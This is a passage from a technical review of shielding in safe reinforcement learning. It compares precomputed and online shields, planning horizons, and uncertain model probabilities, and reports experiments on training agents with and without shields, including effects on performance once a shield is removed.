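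In the two-corridor example, the agent starts with a budget of 50%. It can assign 100% to one corridor and nothing to the other, and the shield then allows the fatal action only in the corridor with the budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows is safe and, under some further assumptions, that it allows every safe policy. Learning is harder, however, because the agent also has to decide how to divide its budget. A heuristic helped with this in their experiments.

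### Dangers beyond the horizon

An action can look safe because its consequences fall beyond the shield's horizon. The agent may then reach a state in which every available action is dangerous, and the shield can only allow the least dangerous one. Brorholt and colleagues measured how much the horizon matters for precomputed shields. In their "crossroads" environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In "gravity", the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in.

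| Horizon | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

In the crossroads environment, a horizon of 75 was no better than one of 6, because the agent still took the dangerous road. In the gravity environment, safety improved steadily as the horizon grew, but the agent lost most of its reward. The horizon made little difference in the other three environments. A designer therefore needs to know how late the dangers appear before choosing a horizon.

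Precomputed shields have an advantage when dangers appear late. A horizon of 100 is feasible when the whole model has 2,000 states, as in the gravity environment, whereas the online shield for Snake already needed more than ten seconds on average at close to 30 turns. If a model is too large to analyse in full and its dangers also appear late, neither method works well without simplifying the model.

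### When the model is wrong

An online shield starts each analysis from the vehicles' observed positions, so a wrong prediction about where a transporter would go does not carry over to later decisions. The designer can also change the map while the robot is running. If a corridor closes for repairs, the next sub-MDP can leave it out, while a precomputed shield needs a new analysis of every state the closure affects.

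Könighofer and colleagues say the method also suits unknown environments. This is true of a factory whose layout becomes available only when the robot arrives, but the shield still needs a map and a behaviour model, and the method doesn't learn either. If the model gives a 1% probability that a transporter will turn into a corridor, but the true figure is 20%, the shield will underestimate that danger at every crossing.

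Brorholt and colleagues deal with wrong probabilities by giving each one a range that narrows as data comes in. If the data suggest that an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. The robust shield was not always safer in their tests. In an aircraft simulation, the agent had collected more data on its first route, which made that route look relatively safe, so the shield kept the agent on it even though a safer one might have existed.

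A strict shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be harmless. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores at random, which it does on 5% of its steps. By default, they recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. Estimating the model and updating the shield require the most computation in their method. An online shield could use new estimates from the next decision on, because it builds a new sub-MDP for each decision.

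Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect data from a simulator before training and use it to estimate a range for each probability. Their shield holds for every set of probabilities within these ranges, which contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence. When they used single best estimates instead, the shield often missed its safety target with small and medium amounts of data. The shields built from ranges met the target, but the agents earned less reward until there was more data, and in one version of Pac-Man, small samples left the ranges too wide to build a shield. The team measured safety on only 15 episodes per configuration, so the main support for the guarantee is the proof.

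Their method can also find which transitions are possible if the designer knows a minimum probability for any transition that can occur. If that minimum is 1%, for example, 500 samples of an action have less than a 1% chance of missing a particular possible outcome. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) goes further and does not require a complete model. It learns the safety of whole options, which are multi-step behaviours much like the robot's tasks, and needs neither planning at runtime nor a backup controller.

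## Training an agent behind the shield and removing it

An agent that trains behind a shield rarely crashes, so it gets little practice at avoiding crashes on its own. Könighofer and colleagues used their Snake game to measure how much a shield helps during training and how well the agent plays after the shield is removed.

A snake can win by eating all its apples before the opponent finishes, or by cutting the opponent off so that it crashes. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie. The opponent is also a trained agent. The game suits the test because playing safe is not enough to win. A snake that always keeps its distance may lose the race for the apples, and cutting off the opponent requires getting close to it.

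### A simple agent that kept its shield

The first experiment used approximate Q-learning. For each corridor it could enter, the agent kept an estimate of future reward, called a Q-value, and updated it as rewards came in. It earned 10 points for an apple and 50 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat. The shield used a horizon of 15 turns.

While training behind the shield, the agent never lost a game through a collision, and its reward was high from the start. After training, it won 96 of 100 games, while an agent trained without a shield won 54.

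The shield stayed on in those games, so the gap does not show that the shielded agent had learned more. The agent can hardly have learned to avoid its opponent, because its Q-values depended only on the distance to the next apple. It could not tell a corridor with a snake in it from an empty one, so the shield had to do all the avoiding.

The rewards during training are also a poor measure of learning, because both agents chose at random 60% of the time to explore. Without a shield, any of those random choices could end the game, however good the agent's estimates were.

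### Four ways to train a better agent

For the journal version, Könighofer and colleagues switched to deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. The network received the map and the positions of both snakes and the apples, so this agent could learn to avoid its opponent. The researchers tried two reward schemes, each on a different map.

| Event | Cautious agent | Reckless agent |
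|---|---|---|
| Eating an apple | +30 | +10 |
| Winning by eating all the apples | +100 | +100 |
| Winning by cutting off the opponent | 0 | +100 |
| Tie | −100 | −50 |
| Losing | −100 | −100 |

Each agent trained for 270,000 steps in one of four setups. One had no shield, and another had a plain shield with λ = 0.01, which normally blocks any corridor with a risk above 1%. The other two had informed shields, with λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.5. An informed shield also gives the agent a reward of −100 for every action it blocks. If the shield blocks two of the three corridors at a crossing, the agent lowers its value estimates for both and then enters the third.

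All the shielded agents earned more than the unshielded one during training. The comparison uses equal numbers of steps because shielded games last longer early in training, so comparing equal numbers of games would have favoured the shielded agents.

Every 10,000 steps, the team paused training and had each policy play 1,000 games without a shield. In these games the order was reversed, and the policies trained without a shield earned more and crashed less. For the cautious agent, training with the informed shield at λ = 0.01 clearly led to fewer crashes than training with the plain shield, but training with the informed shield at λ = 0.5 did not. Shielded training worsened the reckless agent's results even more.

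At the end, each reckless policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one, using λ = 0.01.

| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield | Average reward without a shield | Average reward with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 | 78.1 | 96.0 |
| Plain, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 | 39.1 | 93.3 |
| Informed, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 919 | 60.3 | 97.5 |
| Informed, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 925 | 45.1 | 96.9 |

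The agent from plain shielded training won 208 fewer games when the shield was removed. With the shield on, all four agents, including the one that had never trained with a shield, won between 906 and 925 games, a spread that chance could easily produce. The training method therefore made a large difference without the shield but no clear difference with it.

### What the agent misses behind a shield

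Suppose a corridor on the left leads to an apple, and the opponent is coming down it. An unshielded agent that turns left crashes, loses 100 points and lowers its estimate of that move's value. An agent behind a plain shield never turns left in this situation, but it has often turned left when the corridor was empty and collected apples there. The neural network generalises from those cases, so it may give the blocked move a high value, and the agent would then turn left once the shield is removed.

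The shield can also encourage tactics that depend on it. Könighofer and colleagues observed that all three shielded versions of the reckless agent concentrated on cutting off the opponent instead of eating apples at a safe distance. It makes sense for a snake to approach its opponent while the shield blocks the most dangerous moves, but doing so is much riskier without the shield.

The informed shield was meant to supply the missing experience, but with λ = 0.01 it closed less than half of the 172-win gap between training with the plain shield and training without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. It applies to a move that could lead to a collision several turns later, so the agent may find it harder to identify the actual danger.

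The size of the penalty may be another problem. With λ = 0.01, the agent loses the same 100 points for a move with a 2% risk as for one certain to end in a crash. With λ = 0.5, it loses nothing for a move with a 40% risk. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig tested penalties on a drone with a safety filter, which, like a post-shield, corrects unsafe commands. A penalty that grew with the size of the correction worked best, although they warn that penalties cannot guarantee a safe policy. An agent might likewise learn more from an informed shield if the penalty grew with the risk.

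Even a well-chosen penalty does not teach the agent how to recover from unsafe situations. The agent learns that a move is bad but does not see what follows it. Once the shield is removed, a single mistake may take the agent to a state it never met in training. In their review, Könighofer and colleagues mention this as a general drawback of shielding, since visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise.

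A strict shield can also cause losses by delaying the agent. With λ = 0.01, it keeps the snake away from an apple whenever the route carries a slight risk, which gives the opponent time to finish its own apples. During training, the cautious agent earned slightly less with λ = 0.01 than with λ = 0.5. In the final test of the reckless agent, every defeat with the shield on happened because the opponent finished its apples first. The shield still helped overall, and even the best policy won 43 more games with it.

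### Training with a precomputed shield

Pranger and Könighofer ran two training experiments with shields from TempestPy. In the first, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside a pool of lava. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling in. With risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and fell in only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

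In the second experiment, the agent had to get past a patrolling opponent. The shield allowed no risk and assumed the opponent could move in the most dangerous way, even though the opponent followed a fixed route. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never found a good way to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low.

These results, averaged over five runs, agree with the Snake results on the benefits during training. Pranger and Könighofer do not report how the agents behaved without the shield, so the experiments do not show whether a precomputed shield leaves the same gaps in what an agent learns. It probably does, since the agent misses the same experience whether the shield blocks a move using a stored table or a fresh calculation.

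How much a shield speeds up learning depends on the task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) trained a simulated car on two tasks with a filter that overrode unsafe commands. In one, the car earned more for driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. Chasing the reward brought it close to crashing, and the filter made learning much faster. In the other, the car had to reach a goal among pillars. The shortest path was often safe anyway, so the filter helped less. The car never broke a safety rule in either task with the stricter of the two filters tested, which simulated each command before allowing it.

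### When learning still converges

Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to the best policy in any MDP, given enough experience. Könighofer and colleagues state that these algorithms also converge behind a shield, as long as the shield's restrictions stay fixed.

Let f(s, a) be the action that a post-shield carries out when the agent chooses a in state s. The agent then reaches the next state s′ with probability P(s, f(s, a), s′) and receives the reward for f(s, a). If f never changes, these transition probabilities and rewards define an ordinary MDP, and the usual proofs apply. A fixed pre-shield removes some actions from the MDP.

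An agent trained behind a shield may converge to a poor policy because the shield may have blocked the best one. Oh and colleagues prove that with a "perfect" filter, the agent can still earn as much reward as the best safe policy. Like a classical shield, a perfect filter changes an action only if the agent could no longer be sure of staying safe forever after taking it. The result holds because such a filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and turns every other policy into a safe one. They assume that the filter stays fixed and remains in place after training. Their proof does not cover an online shield, which tolerates some risk and looks only a limited number of turns ahead.

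An online shield may not even meet the condition that its restrictions stay fixed. In the earlier example with tasks a, b and c, suppose the robot arrives twice in the same state, with the transporter heading south. The shield allows a but not b if it had time to update its analysis after the transporter turned, and b but not a if the transporter turned too late for an update. The permitted tasks depend on when the shield did its calculation as well as on the state.

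This inference from the method does not necessarily rule out convergence. If the agent can see the list of permitted tasks, the list can count as part of the state. Each analysis starts from the situation just after the robot's last choice, so the probability of each possible list depends only on that situation, provided that the model, the threshold and the time available for updates stay the same. A simulator that pauses until every update is complete can break the last condition. The real robot cannot pause the transporters, so it would encounter outdated lists that it never saw in training. Using the same time limit in the simulator avoids this.

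Deliberate changes to the shield are more disruptive. When Brorholt and colleagues first updated their shield, after 1,000 episodes, the agent's reward dropped in three of their five environments. The new shield allowed very different actions, and the agent had to adapt its policy before its reward recovered.

No update interval worked best in every environment. In one, an ant had to walk around a predator to reach its goal. Updating every 250 episodes gave a final reward of −10.7, with 9.7% of episodes unsafe, while updating every 1,500 gave a reward of 6.2, with 3.7% unsafe. In another, where the agent had to avoid sinkholes, it earned 85 points with an interval of 500 episodes and 54 with an interval of 1,500.

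### Keeping the shield in deployment

Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a shield after training, whether or not it trained with one. The simplest option is to keep the same shield, with the same model, horizon and threshold. Oh and colleagues give the same advice for safety filters, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that an agent's dependence on its filter is harmless if the filter stays on.

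In a more recent example, *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained four-legged robots to race past an opponent to a touchdown line. A robot that fell, left the field or caused a collision lost at once. They first trained a safety filter against a worst-case opponent, then trained the playing policy with the filter on, and kept it on during matches. In simulation, their policies beat those from eight other safe-learning methods. Wu and colleagues stress that the filter has to be the same in training and deployment, because the policy adapts to its corrections.

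Adding a shield only after training is riskier than the Snake results suggest. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a small drone without a safety filter to follow a path, then switched one on. The drone followed the path poorly because its controller had not learned to allow for the filter's corrections. A controller trained with the filter flew more smoothly. The snake probably adapted more easily because it only had to pick another corridor at a crossing, whereas a drone's filter adjusts its movements continuously. A designer who adds a shield after training should therefore test the agent and shield together before deployment.

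The designer should also test the agent without the shield, since a sensor or the shield's computer may fail. If such failures are likely and crashes in the simulator do no harm, the Snake results favour training without a shield and adding one for deployment, since the agent trained this way lost the fewest wins when its shield was removed. If the agent trains on the real robot, the shield has to be on from the start. In either case, a robot that loses its shield while working should stop at the nearest safe waiting place rather than continue on its learned policy alone.
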